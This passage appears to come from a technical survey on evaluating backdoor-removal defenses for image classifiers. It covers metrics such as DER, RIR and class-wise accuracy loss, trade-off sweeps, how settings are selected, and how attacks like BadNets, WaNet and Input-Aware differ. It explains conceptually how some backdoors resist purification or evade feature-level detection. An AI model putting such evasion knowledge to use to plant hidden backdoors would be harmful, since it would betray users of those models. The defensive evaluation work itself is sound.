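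DER also can't be checked without the backdoored model's starting values. Zhu and colleagues report plain fine-tuning against SIG in two tables, with the same clean accuracy (90.47%) and ASR (5.74%) in both, but with a DER of 0.961 in one and 0.940 in the other. The tables list different figures for the backdoored model, and several entries in the second seem to have slipped by one column. Readers can spot this only because both tables include the model's results before purification.

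### The robust improvement rate

Wu and colleagues define a second combined score, the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

RIR = [max(0, −ΔR-Acc) − max(0, ΔC-Acc) + 1] / 2

R-Acc is robust accuracy, and ΔR-Acc is R-Acc before purification minus R-Acc after. Purification normally raises R-Acc, which makes ΔR-Acc negative, so the minus sign in front of ΔR-Acc turns it into a positive gain.

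RIR gives different scores to the two versions of the airplane example. In both, ASR falls from 98% to 3% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91.5%, so DER is 0.9675 each time. Assume that robust accuracy before purification was 2%, the highest value that an ASR of 98% allows. If it rises to 90%, RIR is (0.88 − 0.015 + 1) / 2 = 0.9325. If it rises only to 50%, RIR is 0.7325. The model that answers "frog" to everything has an RIR of only about 0.14. Frogs make up one in nine of the triggered images, so its robust accuracy rises by about 9 points, while its clean accuracy falls by 82.

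Like DER, RIR weights its two components equally and ignores gains in clean accuracy. Its maximum is limited by the accuracy of a clean model, which robust accuracy can hardly exceed. For a PreAct-ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of about 58%, the highest realistic RIR is about 0.79, so a score of 0.75 is close to perfect, while the same score on CIFAR-10 is mediocre.

### Damage to individual classes

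All the measures so far average over classes. A classifier can keep its overall clean accuracy but become much worse at recognising one class, and the team that downloaded the checkpoint may need that class. In a preprint from September 2026, Song and colleagues measure this damage by comparing each class's clean accuracy before and after purification.

For class c, let R_c be the change in clean accuracy. The preservation loss D_c is the size of the fall if accuracy fell, and zero otherwise:

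D_c = max(0, −R_c)

The worst-class preservation loss, D_max, is the largest D_c. It does not reveal whether one class suffered or many did, so Song and colleagues add a tail preservation loss. In their main analysis this is the average D_c over the worst-hit fifth of the classes, which means 2 classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. The general formula is the one that finance uses for conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases:

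D_tail = min over η of [η + (1 / ((1 − α)C)) Σ max(0, D_c − η)]

C is the number of classes, α = 0.8 selects the worst fifth of them, and η is a cut-off that the minimisation sets. The formula is needed when a fifth of the classes is not a whole number, as on GTSRB, where it is 8.6.

Song and colleagues tested FT, FP, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3 against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. For each dataset and attack, they trained one backdoored model and purified it three times with each method, using a different random clean set each time. From each run they kept the version with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, so every model in the results would pass a conventional evaluation. FT and NAD never got the ASR down to 10% against Input-Aware, so the results cover 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method.

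When ANP removed BadNets from the CIFAR-100 model, overall clean accuracy fell by 1.91 points, but accuracy on one class fell by 52 points. D3 lowered the Input-Aware model's attack success rate to 0.05% and raised its overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst class fell by an average of 25 points, ranging from 24 to 26 across runs.

Two effects hide such losses. The first is dilution. When all C classes have equally many test images, a loss of δ points in one class lowers overall accuracy by δ/C points. ANP's 52-point loss therefore lowers overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.52 points. The same loss would lower it by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 and would be almost invisible on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

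The other effect is compensation, in which gains in some classes cancel losses in others. D3's worst-hit 20 classes lost 11.13 points on average, which by itself would lower overall accuracy by about 2.2 points. Since overall accuracy rose by 0.72, the other 80 classes must have gained about 3.7 points on average. Overall clean accuracy rose in 26 of the 48 combinations, which undermines the argument that DER can safely ignore such rises. One likely reason for the rises is that some backdoored models start with lower clean accuracy than they could reach. The Input-Aware model had a clean accuracy of only 63.57% on CIFAR-100, so further training on clean images could improve many classes while harming others.

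For that model, the choice of score reverses much of the ranking. The DER values below follow from the averages Song and colleagues report and a starting ASR of 86.25%. Changes and losses are in percentage points.

| Method | ASR | Change in clean accuracy | DER | Worst-class loss | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 0.93 | 25.00 | 11.13 |
| ANP | 4.97% | +0.22 | 0.91 | 11.33 | 6.35 |
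| I-BAU | 4.82% | −0.69 | 0.90 | 29.50 | 15.88 |
| FP | 8.35% | +5.17 | 0.89 | 9.67 | 3.60 |

FP has the lowest DER of the four methods and leaves the highest ASR, but it is best on all three measures of ordinary performance. Choosing a method therefore involves a tradeoff between lowering ASR and preserving ordinary performance, which DER alone does not show.

In 36 of the 48 combinations that Song and colleagues tested, the attack's target class was never the worst-hit, although they cite earlier work in which unlearning a backdoor damaged that class disproportionately. On GTSRB with WaNet, the target lost nothing under any method, while the worst-hit other class lost between 5 and 16 points. ANP is the main exception. The class that lost 52 points was the target, and the target was also ANP's worst-hit class on CIFAR-100 with WaNet.

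There is also no fixed group of fragile classes for an evaluator to watch. Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit fifth of classes under different methods by dividing the number of classes that two sets share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.22, compared with about 0.11 for two randomly chosen fifths. Knowing which classes one method damages therefore helps little in predicting which ones another will damage.

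The results held for two other target classes and two other architectures on CIFAR-100, although the amounts varied widely. ANP's tail loss against WaNet was 2.63 points on VGG19-BN and 15.42 on PreAct-ResNet18. On GTSRB, whose classes differ in size, Song and colleagues also calculated clean accuracy with every class weighted equally. It stayed level or rose in 14 of 16 combinations, but all 16 had a tail loss above zero. An equally weighted accuracy is still an average, so it can hide losses in individual classes. Some purifications did little harm. When RNP, another pruning method, removed SIG from a CIFAR-10 model, no class lost more than about 1.5 points.

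Worst-class loss is hard to interpret because it is the largest of many noisy measurements. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so each image counts for one percentage point, and some class will lose a few points after almost any further training. The smallest worst-class loss across the CIFAR-100 combinations was 9 points, from plain fine-tuning that raised overall accuracy by almost 2 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain losses of 25 or 52 points. Still, every model in the study began with a backdoor, so the figures do not separate the damage caused by removing the backdoor from the normal effects of retraining on a small dataset. Running the same method on a model without a backdoor would provide a comparison.

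Unlike ASR, class-wise loss requires no trigger, so the team can measure it on the suspect checkpoint by comparing each class's accuracy before and after purification. The team has to set aside trusted images that the purification method never sees. It needs enough of them in each class, because with 20 images, a single changed prediction moves that class's accuracy by 5 percentage points.

### Confidence and running time

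TrojanZoo reports the two differences inside DER separately, which avoids weighting them arbitrarily against each other. It also reports two confidence scores, one of which is the average probability that the model assigns to the true class on clean images. A drop in this score would affect a system that passes uncertain cases to a person, even if accuracy stayed the same.

Trojan misclassification confidence is the model's average confidence in the target class over the triggered images on which the attack still succeeds. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pang and colleagues, Fine-Pruning left the Latent Backdoor attack working on about 72% of triggered images, with an average confidence of 0.82, so an operator could not rely on low confidence to catch the remaining attacks.

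This measure becomes hard to interpret when few attacks succeed. Fine-Pruning and adversarial retraining lowered the ASR of BadNets almost equally, but the remaining confidence was 0.60 after Fine-Pruning and 0.84 after adversarial retraining. For seven of the eight attacks, adversarial retraining left an ASR between 9.9% and 10.5%. A model without a backdoor would also have an ASR of about 10% on ten balanced classes if the test included images of the target class. The confidence of 0.84 may therefore come largely from images that the model classified correctly, rather than from a firmer backdoor.

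Fine-Pruning took about 35 minutes per model, and adversarial retraining took almost five hours on the same graphics card.

### The numbers to report together

For each attack and method, a comparison needs at least the following:

- clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy, each before and after purification, with target-class images excluded from the triggered test set
- the worst-class preservation loss, with the number of test images in that class
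- the ASR and robust accuracy of a model trained without the backdoor, on the same triggered images

Readers can calculate DER and RIR from the first item, so a paper can report them as well, but readers can't recover the other values from DER alone. Tail loss is worth adding when there are many classes. The clean model requires one extra training run per dataset and architecture, and the evaluator can reuse it for every method and attack.

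## Drawing and comparing trade-off curves

All of these numbers describe one purified model, but most purification methods can produce many different models from the same checkpoint. Fine-tuning can run for one epoch or a hundred, and ANP can delete a few neurons or several hundred. A stronger setting usually removes more of the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy further. If an evaluator runs one method at a weak setting and another at a strong one, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference in ASR and clean accuracy comes from the methods and how much from the settings. A comparison therefore needs each method's trade-off curve, which is the set of ASR and clean accuracy pairs that the method reaches as its strength varies.

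### How much the settings matter

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues varied one setting per defense and found that NAD and the pruning methods (ANP, CLP and EP) were far more sensitive to these changes than I-BAU. ABL's results also varied little. They attribute the stability of I-BAU and ABL to the way both methods identify or reconstruct suspicious samples and then make the model unlearn them. The tests covered only BadNets and Blended backdoors, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

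A single published result is therefore more informative about I-BAU than about ANP. Stable results can still be poor, however. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, the Blended attack still worked on about half of the triggered images after I-BAU, and a defender has little chance of improving on that by adjusting a setting that has little influence. I-BAU also has several other settings, and a test that varies only one doesn't measure the effect of the rest.

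### Running the sweep

To draw a curve, an evaluator runs each method at a series of strengths:

1. Fix one backdoored model, one clean set and one pair of clean and triggered test sets for all methods.
2. For each method, choose the setting to vary and its values before looking at any results. The weakest value should leave the model almost unchanged, and the strongest should visibly damage it.
3. Purify the model at each value and measure clean accuracy and ASR.
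4. Plot the loss of clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical axis, so that better results lie towards the bottom left.
5. Discard dominated points. A point is dominated if another one is at least as good on both measurements and better on one of them.

The horizontal axis has to extend below zero, because purification sometimes raises clean accuracy.

Song and colleagues point out that purification methods share no common notion of strength, so they vary something different in each. Their grid is a useful starting point:

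| Method | What varies | Values | Computation for the whole sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | Epochs | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | One run of 100 epochs |
| FP | Share of channels pruned | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Seven runs of 100 epochs |
| NAD | Epochs of student training | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20 | 10 epochs for the teacher, 20 for the student |
| ANP | Pruning threshold | 0 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 | One mask optimisation of 2,000 iterations |
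| I-BAU | Completed unlearning rounds | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 | One run of 10 rounds |
| D3 | Epochs | As for FT | One run of 100 epochs |

Most of these sweeps take no more compute than a single run at full strength, because the evaluator only has to save the model along the way. This slightly changes what the points mean, because a model saved partway through a long run can differ from one trained in a shorter run. Song and colleagues lower the learning rate for FT and D3 gradually over 100 epochs, and after 10 epochs it is still at about 98% of its starting value. A defender who planned a 10-epoch run would normally let it fall to zero by the end.

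A sweep also shows the effect of only the setting it varies. Song and colleagues vary NAD's training time but fix its attention-loss weight, which Wu and colleagues found decisive. Against BadNets on CIFAR-100, NAD lost 8.98 points of clean accuracy on ResNet-18 and only 0.49 on PreAct-ResNet18. The architecture may not be the only cause of this difference, because the attention loss covered more layers on PreAct-ResNet18. When two settings both matter, it is better to vary them together and keep the non-dominated combinations.

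### Comparing methods at an equal accuracy loss

Suppose an evaluator sweeps two methods, P and Q, on the same backdoored model and gets these invented results:

| Setting | P: accuracy loss | P: ASR | Q: accuracy loss | Q: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 points | 40% | 1 point | 20% |
| Medium | 2 points | 12% | 2.5 points | 15% |
| Strong | 6 points | 2% | 4 points | 10% |

Within each method, no setting dominates another. A defender who can run both methods has no reason to use Q's medium setting, because P's medium setting loses less accuracy and leaves a lower ASR. The other five settings all stay on the combined trade-off curve, alternating between P and Q.

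To compare the methods, the evaluator fixes a budget for the accuracy loss and takes each method's lowest ASR within it.

| Accuracy budget | Best ASR with P | Best ASR with Q | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% | 20% | Q |
| 2 points | 12% | 20% | P |
| 4 points | 12% | 10% | Q |
| 6 points | 2% | 10% | P |

An author who picked the budget after seeing these results could present either method as the winner. The budget should come from the application, and the evaluator should state it in advance or report results for several budgets. Using DER doesn't remove the need to choose a budget, because under its equal weighting P's strong setting would score highest, and that setting is no use to someone who can accept losing only two points.

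The table above counts only settings that the evaluator ran, because straight lines between the points can be misleading. Interpolating between P's first two points would give an ASR of about 31% at a loss of one point, but nobody has measured a model there, and ASR can drop sharply between settings. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), which introduced the pruning method of that name, describes sharp drops in ASR once between 68% and 82% of all neurons were gone, depending on the backdoor. If two neighbouring settings differ greatly in ASR, a few more runs between them are worthwhile.

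Sometimes no setting in a sweep gives an acceptable trade-off. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), whose defence also prunes neurons, two neighbouring thresholds gave the best trade-offs. One lowered ASR from 81.61% to 48.42%, and the stricter one lowered it to 42.99% but reduced accuracy further. Neither point dominates the other, but at both the backdoor still works on more than two in five triggered images.

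BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo mostly report single points for defenses. BackdoorBench plots clean accuracy against ASR, but with one mark for each pair of attack and defense. Most marks lie at about the same clean accuracy as the undefended models, and the paper concludes that most defenses weaken the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. The shared accuracy level supports only the claim about accuracy. TrojanZoo gives Fine-Pruning and adversarial retraining one point each, and argues that Fine-Pruning fails against Latent Backdoor because the attack spreads its trigger response over all neurons. That may be right, but without a sweep of pruning levels, we can't rule out that heavier pruning might remove the backdoor with less loss of clean accuracy than adversarial retraining.

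TrojanZoo uses a curve-based measure, the efficacy-specificity AUC, to evaluate attacks rather than defenses. Pang and colleagues vary the share of triggered inputs in the training data, keep the resulting loss of clean accuracy within 3%, and rescale ASR and accuracy loss to the range 0 to 1. They then calculate the area under the curve relating the two. A small area means that the attacker can raise ASR substantially with little loss of clean accuracy. Of the attacks compared, IMC had the smallest area.

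A similar area for defenses would give each method a single score, but it would have the same two problems. Rescaling removes the actual ASR levels, so a method that lowers ASR from 90% to 70% could score the same as one that lowers it from 90% to zero. Without rescaling, the score depends on the range of budgets. Averaged over all budgets from one to six points, Q has the lower ASR, at 14.5% compared with 17.6% for P. If the range starts at two points instead, P has the lower ASR, at 12% compared with 13.1% for Q.

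### Choosing a setting without the trigger

A curve shows what a method can do, but a defender has to pick one operating point on it without being able to measure ASR. *Fine-Pruning* acknowledged this problem in 2018. A benchmark that picks each method's best setting by its ASR on the test set reports results for settings the defender could not have known to choose.

Published comparisons use three main rules to pick the setting, and these rules give different results on the hypothetical curves. For the last row, we assume that P's inventors recommend the mild setting and Q's inventors the medium one.

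| Selection rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| ASR at most 10%, then highest clean accuracy | 6 points lost, ASR 2% | 4 points lost, ASR 10% |
| Strongest setting within a two-point accuracy budget | 2 points lost, ASR 12% | 1 point lost, ASR 20% |
| Published defaults | 0.5 points lost, ASR 40% | 2.5 points lost, ASR 15% |

**Selection by true ASR.** Song and colleagues use the rule in the first row, with ASR measured on the real trigger. The rule suits their study of class-wise damage, but it makes their ASR figures unsuitable for ranking methods. It favours the most accurate setting that passes the ASR limit, which is often a weak one just below that limit. On CIFAR-10 with WaNet, FT's selected models have an average ASR of 9.83%, and a stronger setting might have lowered it further. The rule may also partly explain FP's low DER in the previous section's CIFAR-100 comparison.

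Song and colleagues also average only over the runs in which some setting passed, and mark a combination as "NQ", for not qualified, if none of the three runs did. On GTSRB with WaNet, only one of FT's runs qualified, so its strong reported results, an ASR of 2.96% and a gain of 0.87 points in clean accuracy, come from that run alone. In the other two, FT never brought ASR down to 10% at any setting in the sweep. Anyone who uses this rule should report the number of qualifying runs next to the average.

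**Selection by an accuracy budget.** A defender can always measure clean accuracy, so the team with the suspicious checkpoint could follow the rule in the second row. It was also the original rule for pruning. In *Fine-Pruning*, the defender prunes until validation accuracy drops below a preset level. With pruning alone, ASR fell from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The defender would have seen acceptable accuracy in all three cases, with no way of knowing that the traffic-sign backdoor still worked about a third of the time.

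The rule works only if pruning lowers ASR before it lowers clean accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a case where the order was reversed. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model, and in this paper a central server pruned the model after training. The server had no triggered images, so it stopped pruning when test accuracy fell by more than 1% between two checks. For a backdoor that made the model read the digit 9 as 0, ASR began to fall only after accuracy had dropped, so a server with a strict accuracy limit could stop just before pruning began to weaken the backdoor.

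Evaluators still use this rule. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which presents a new attack, stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%. It also tests parameter clipping, which limits how large any weight can be, and reports the strongest clipping that keeps the drop within 5%. This budget is larger than the losses in most purification papers. It is reasonable for testing an attack because it gives the defenses a better chance, but the same defenses would look weaker to a user who could accept only a one-point drop.

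An accuracy budget does not help choose a setting if clean accuracy never falls. Clean accuracy rose in more than half of Song and colleagues' combinations, and in such cases the strongest setting within the budget may be the last one in the sweep, which makes the result depend on where the evaluator stopped. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* treats fine-tuning as a method that trivially succeeds with enough epochs, because it eventually amounts to retraining. This is doubtful with a small clean set, since even 100 epochs of fine-tuning were not enough against Input-Aware in Song and colleagues' main experiments.

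The size of the defender's validation set limits how tight a budget can be. With 500 images, a one-point loss in accuracy is only five images, so chance could determine which setting comes out best.

**Published defaults.** A defender can also use the published default settings, since this rule requires no measurements. But the rule ignores clean accuracy, which the defender can measure. Abad and colleagues saw clean accuracy collapse on ImageNet-1K under default settings. A real defender would notice such a collapse immediately and try a weaker setting. The results show that the defaults do not carry over to a new dataset, but not whether the methods could work there with other settings.

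### Tuning on a known attack

Wu and Wang suggest that substitute models with known backdoors can help a defender choose a setting as well as a method. ASR on the known backdoor is, in effect, an estimate of the risk that remains in the suspect model.

They tested the idea on ANP by fixing the pruning threshold at 0.2 and varying α, a coefficient that balances the network's accuracy on clean images against accuracy when ANP disturbs the neurons. For BadNets, Blended and a clean-label attack, ASR stayed low until α exceeded 0.5. A defender who tuned on BadNets alone would have found 0.2 a good value, and it also worked well against Blended.

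This is encouraging, but it covers one method and three attacks, and other results are less favourable. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, ANP nearly eliminated BadNets but left Blended mostly intact. If they used the same settings for both, success against BadNets was a poor predictor of success against Blended. BackdoorBench's results for NAD suggest a similar problem. A defender who tuned NAD on an easy backdoor would have good reason to choose a low attention weight, which preserves accuracy but fails against Blended.

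Even knowing the type of attack may not be enough. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) re-examined a face-recognition backdoor, triggered by sunglasses, that Fine-Pruning had removed. The paper retrained the backdoor with different settings, such as learning rate, batch size and optimizer, and found a version on which Fine-Pruning failed. In that version, clean images also activated the backdoor neurons, so pruning inactive neurons missed them. A defender who downloads a checkpoint does not know how the attacker trained it, so the practice models should vary in training settings as well as triggers.

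A benchmark can test this way of tuning. For each attack, the evaluator chooses a setting using only the other attacks, for instance the setting with the highest clean accuracy among those that keep ASR at or below 10% on all of them. The evaluator then applies this setting to the left-out attack and reports the result. A defender could get the same result if the practice models resemble the suspect one. A method whose best setting differs greatly from attack to attack will do badly in this test, even if its curves look excellent.

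### Default settings and equal tuning effort

Anyone comparing many defenses has to decide how much to tune each one. Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default settings from its official code, because they found that most developers had chosen their settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unknown scenario. They consider this the only fair and realistic option, but acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defenses as a result.

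An evaluator who uses each method's default settings cannot tune them to favour a particular method, and many practitioners will never change the defaults. But the defaults suit the conditions in which the inventors chose them, often CIFAR-10 and a ResNet. On a different dataset, a method with robust defaults can beat one that would do better if both were tuned. That ranking is relevant to someone who intends to run the code unchanged, but it can mislead someone who is prepared to tune.

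Unequal tuning effort distorts comparisons in a different way. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their measured ASR differs only by chance from one setting to the next. If an author tries 20 settings of a new method and one of an older method, then reports the lowest ASR for each, the new method has a 20/21 chance (about 95%) of coming out ahead. Authors also know which settings of their own method matter, but may tune a competitor's method using settings that have little effect. Abad and colleagues list biased selection of settings among the flaws of the literature, but they do not measure the size of the resulting advantage.

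Under their guidelines, authors should either compare defaults with defaults or give every defense the same tuning effort. Effort can mean the number of settings or the computing time. In Song and colleagues' grid, FP has seven settings and FT has nine, but FP's settings take 700 epochs of training in total and FT's take 100. An evaluator can equalise either measure and should state which.

The most informative plot for each attack shows every method's full sweep from the same backdoored model. Each curve marks three operating points: the published default, the setting a defender would choose using an accuracy budget or known attacks, and the setting with the lowest true ASR within the same budget. The gap between the last two is the additional ASR that results from not knowing the trigger. A method with a slightly worse curve but a small gap may well be the better choice for a team with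 a suspicious checkpoint.

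## Choosing the attacks

A trade-off curve describes one backdoored model, and the same purification method can produce a very different curve on a model with another kind of trigger. The choice of attacks therefore affects which method ranks best.

### What each attack makes the network learn

A defender who has only the weights should care more about what the network had to learn to respond to a trigger than about how the trigger looks to a person, which is how papers often describe triggers.

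With BadNets, the network has to recognise one small pattern in one place. Wu and colleagues suspect that this creates a path of strongly activated neurons through the network. Pruning can cut a concentrated path like this by deleting a few neurons. Adversarial unlearning is also well suited to it, because a small perturbation of the input can have much the same effect as the pattern.

Blended spreads its pattern over the whole image, so the backdoor does not depend on any single region. Networks also learn it early. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the loss on Blended training examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones. The loss on BadNets examples fell more slowly than on clean ones, possibly because the random image changes that are standard in training disturb the small patch BadNets uses.

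The same benchmark suggests one reason fine-tuning removes BadNets so easily. Wu and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves upwards around the backdoored weights, separately for clean and triggered images. For several attacks that use one trigger for all images, including SIG, the loss was flatter on triggered images than on clean ones. BadNets was an exception, with a very sharp loss on triggered images. Flatness helps a backdoor survive changes in the weights, so a backdoor in a sharp region should be easier to remove. But the loss was also sharp for WaNet and Input-Aware, and plain fine-tuning fails badly against Input-Aware, so sharpness explains only part of the difference.

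WaNet warps the image without adding a pattern, so the perturbations that I-BAU finds can only approximate the trigger. The attacker also controls training, and uses this to teach the network to react to one particular warp and ignore similar distortions. The attacker does this by adding "cross samples", which are images with other warps and correct labels. The version that Song and colleagues used had two cross samples for each image with the real warp.

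Input-Aware uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every image. Its cross samples carry a trigger made for another image but keep their correct label, so the classifier has to learn whether a trigger belongs to the image it appears on. There may therefore be no single trigger that works on all images for a defender to find. The triggers are often easy to see, because the attack doesn't limit their visibility, but the backdoor can still be hard to remove from the weights.

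Clean-label attacks create a different difficulty because the network learns the trigger as another feature of the altered images' true class. The label-consistent attack (LC) strengthens this effect by distorting the images so that their content is hard for a network to recognise, then adding a small pattern in each corner as a more reliable cue. SIG relies on its wave pattern alone. Narcissus uses a trigger that Abad and colleagues call semantically integrated because it resembles the features the network already uses to recognise the target class. The closer this resemblance, the more likely that removing the backdoor will also damage recognition of the target class.

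Some attackers go further and make the features that a network computes from triggered images look ordinary. Adap-Blend does this, although a person can see its trigger. Abad and colleagues describe WaNet as the reverse, hard to see in the image but detectable in the features. They mention one attack, Grond, that is inconspicuous in the image, the features and the weights. Such attacks threaten any purification method that needs to tell backdoor neurons from ordinary ones.

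### How the order of the methods changes

The experiments of Song and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. Since all the models they selected have an ASR of at most 10%, we can rank the methods by their change in clean accuracy. These are the results for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18, in percentage points:

| Method | BadNets | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP | −0.55 | −1.14 | +5.17 |
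| ANP | −1.91 | +2.20 | +0.22 |
| I-BAU | −4.60 | −1.46 | −0.69 |
| D3 | −7.72 | −7.07 | +0.72 |
| FT | −0.58 | +1.98 | ASR never low enough |
| NAD | −8.98 | −3.14 | ASR never low enough |
| Runs that reached an ASR of 10% | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

Only four methods have results for all three attacks. From best to worst, they rank FP, ANP, I-BAU, D3 against BadNets; ANP, FP, I-BAU, D3 against WaNet; and FP, D3, ANP, I-BAU against Input-Aware. A paper that tested only Input-Aware would therefore place D3 second, although it ranks last against the other two attacks.

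Kendall's rank correlation, usually written τ, expresses the agreement between two rankings as a number. It considers every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Four methods form six pairs. The rankings under BadNets and Input-Aware agree on four of these pairs, with FP ahead of each of the other three methods and ANP ahead of I-BAU. They disagree on the other two, D3 versus ANP and D3 versus I-BAU, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 1/3.

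That is weak agreement, since 9 of the 24 possible orderings of four methods would agree with the BadNets ranking at least this well. The BadNets and WaNet rankings agree better, with τ = 2/3. The WaNet and Input-Aware rankings have τ = 0.

These values leave out FT and NAD, which makes the agreement look better than it is. Plain fine-tuning (FT) performs about as well as FP against BadNets and is second only to ANP against WaNet, but it failed against Input-Aware on all three datasets. This failure would matter far more to a defender than a change in ranking between two methods that both work.

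How much the attack reorders the four methods also depends on the dataset and architecture:

| Dataset and architecture | Order against BadNets | Order against Input-Aware | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FP, D3, ANP, I-BAU | FP, D3, ANP, I-BAU | 1 |
| GTSRB, PreAct-ResNet18 | FP, D3, ANP, I-BAU | FP, D3, I-BAU, ANP | 2/3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | FP, ANP, I-BAU, D3 | FP, D3, ANP, I-BAU | 1/3 |
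| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet18 | FP, ANP, I-BAU, D3 | I-BAU, ANP, D3, FP | −1/3 |

The two attacks give the same ranking on CIFAR-10, so an evaluator who used only that dataset could reasonably conclude that BadNets was a sufficient test. But on CIFAR-100 with PreAct-ResNet18, FP drops from first place to last. The value of 1/3 for ResNet-18 is the same for the two other target classes that Song and colleagues tried.

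On VGG19-BN, FT and NAD do remove Input-Aware and raise clean accuracy by more than 4 points, while I-BAU fails. The attack may be weaker on this architecture. Wu and colleagues found that three other attacks whose triggers vary with the image, including WaNet, generally had a lower ASR on VGG19-BN than on networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer.

Some gaps in these rankings are small. D3 beats ANP by only half a point against Input-Aware on CIFAR-100, and each figure is an average over at most three purification runs on a single backdoored model. D3's large losses on the other two attacks are harder to attribute to chance, but the ranking rule may partly explain them. D3's selected models have an ASR between 0.05% and 2.06%, well under the 10% limit, and lowering ASR further below that limit does not improve a method's rank.

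The starting model probably matters too. On CIFAR-100, the Input-Aware model began with a clean accuracy about 6 points below that of the WaNet model. FP and D3 can recover some of this gap through further training, but ANP can recover little of it. Part of the reordering may therefore reflect how well each attacker trained the model rather than the kind of trigger.

Clean-label attacks can also reverse a ranking. In Song and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, FST was clearly better than RNP against LC, with an ASR of 0.36% versus 9.25% and a clean accuracy loss of 0.40 points versus 2.05. Against SIG, their ASRs were similar, but FST lost 0.78 points of clean accuracy and RNP lost almost none.

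### Easy attacks, hard attacks and exceptions

BackdoorBench covers more attacks and defenses, and its results suggest a rough order of difficulty. With PreAct-ResNet18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, Wu and colleagues found that most defenses had a high DER against BadNets. Blended is just as old, but most defenses had a low DER against it on all four datasets, and Wu and colleagues recommend it as a strong baseline. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning removed BadNets but not Blended.

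Abad and colleagues found an even wider gap on CIFAR-100. NAD lowered the ASR of patch-like triggers to 1% or less while clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, the methods with the lowest ASR mostly ruined the model's clean accuracy. It fell to single digits under AIBD, which works on trained models, and under Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%, but it has to control the training process, so the team with the downloaded checkpoint could not use it.

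Attacks don't have a single order of difficulty that holds for every defense, so testing only the hardest one is not enough. Abad and colleagues report that compatibility clustering, a defense that filters the training data, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, although most other defenses stop this attack easily. Purification methods show a milder form of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, NAD lost 6.71 points of clean accuracy when removing BadNets and only 2.29 points when removing WaNet. Simple attacks are easy to run and should stay in the test.

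Some datasets can also hide differences between attacks. Abad and colleagues found that the choice between BadNets, Blended and WaNet hardly mattered on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but was decisive on CIFAR-100.

### Making sure the attack works

An attack can test a purification defense only if it succeeds before purification. Abad and colleagues report the ASR of each attack without any defense, averaged over their poisoning rates, and several values are very low. Narcissus reached between 47% and 84% on CIFAR-100, depending on the architecture, but stayed below 0.2% on MNIST and below 2% on ImageNet-1K. AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, exceeded 95% on CIFAR-100 but stayed below 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. If either attack had an ASR of 1% on ImageNet-1K after purification, crediting the defense would be a mistake, because the attack had already failed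 without it. Abad and colleagues left some such cases out of their results for this reason.

Attacks with the same name can also vary widely in strength. The Blended attack of Abad and colleagues had an average ASR of only 51% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, while that of Wei and colleagues worked almost every time on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate accounts for some of this, but every attack has other settings, such as patch size or the opacity of a blended pattern. In tests by Wu and colleagues, LC lost much of its effect when its corner patterns had less than a fifth of their full strength.

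Most experiments use the same trigger for training and testing, but an attacker could use a stronger one at test time. Wu and colleagues trained models with one blending ratio and tested them with others, and the stronger triggers had a higher ASR. A purified model that ignores the original trigger might still react to a more opaque one. Testing one stronger version adds very little computation because it requires no additional training.

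### What published papers test

Most papers use fewer kinds of attack than these results call for. The 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed typically used between one and five attacks, and BadNets and Blended were the most common. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. The review lists SIG as the newest, from 2021, but SIG came out in 2019, so the selection is slightly older than the review indicates.

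The commonly used attacks also resemble each other. Most change the labels and use a visible trigger, and Abad and colleagues found only one case with a dynamically generated trigger. Only 9 of the 183 papers report any measure of how inconspicuous the attacks are. The review recommends choosing attacks that are hard to notice in different places (the image, the features or the weights) over adding more of the same kind.

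About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. The share is roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. But Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know the mechanism. This is hard to reconcile with the 58% unless many of those papers only discuss such an attacker or try a weak one. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of papers that seriously test an adaptive attack.

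### Why adaptive attacks matter

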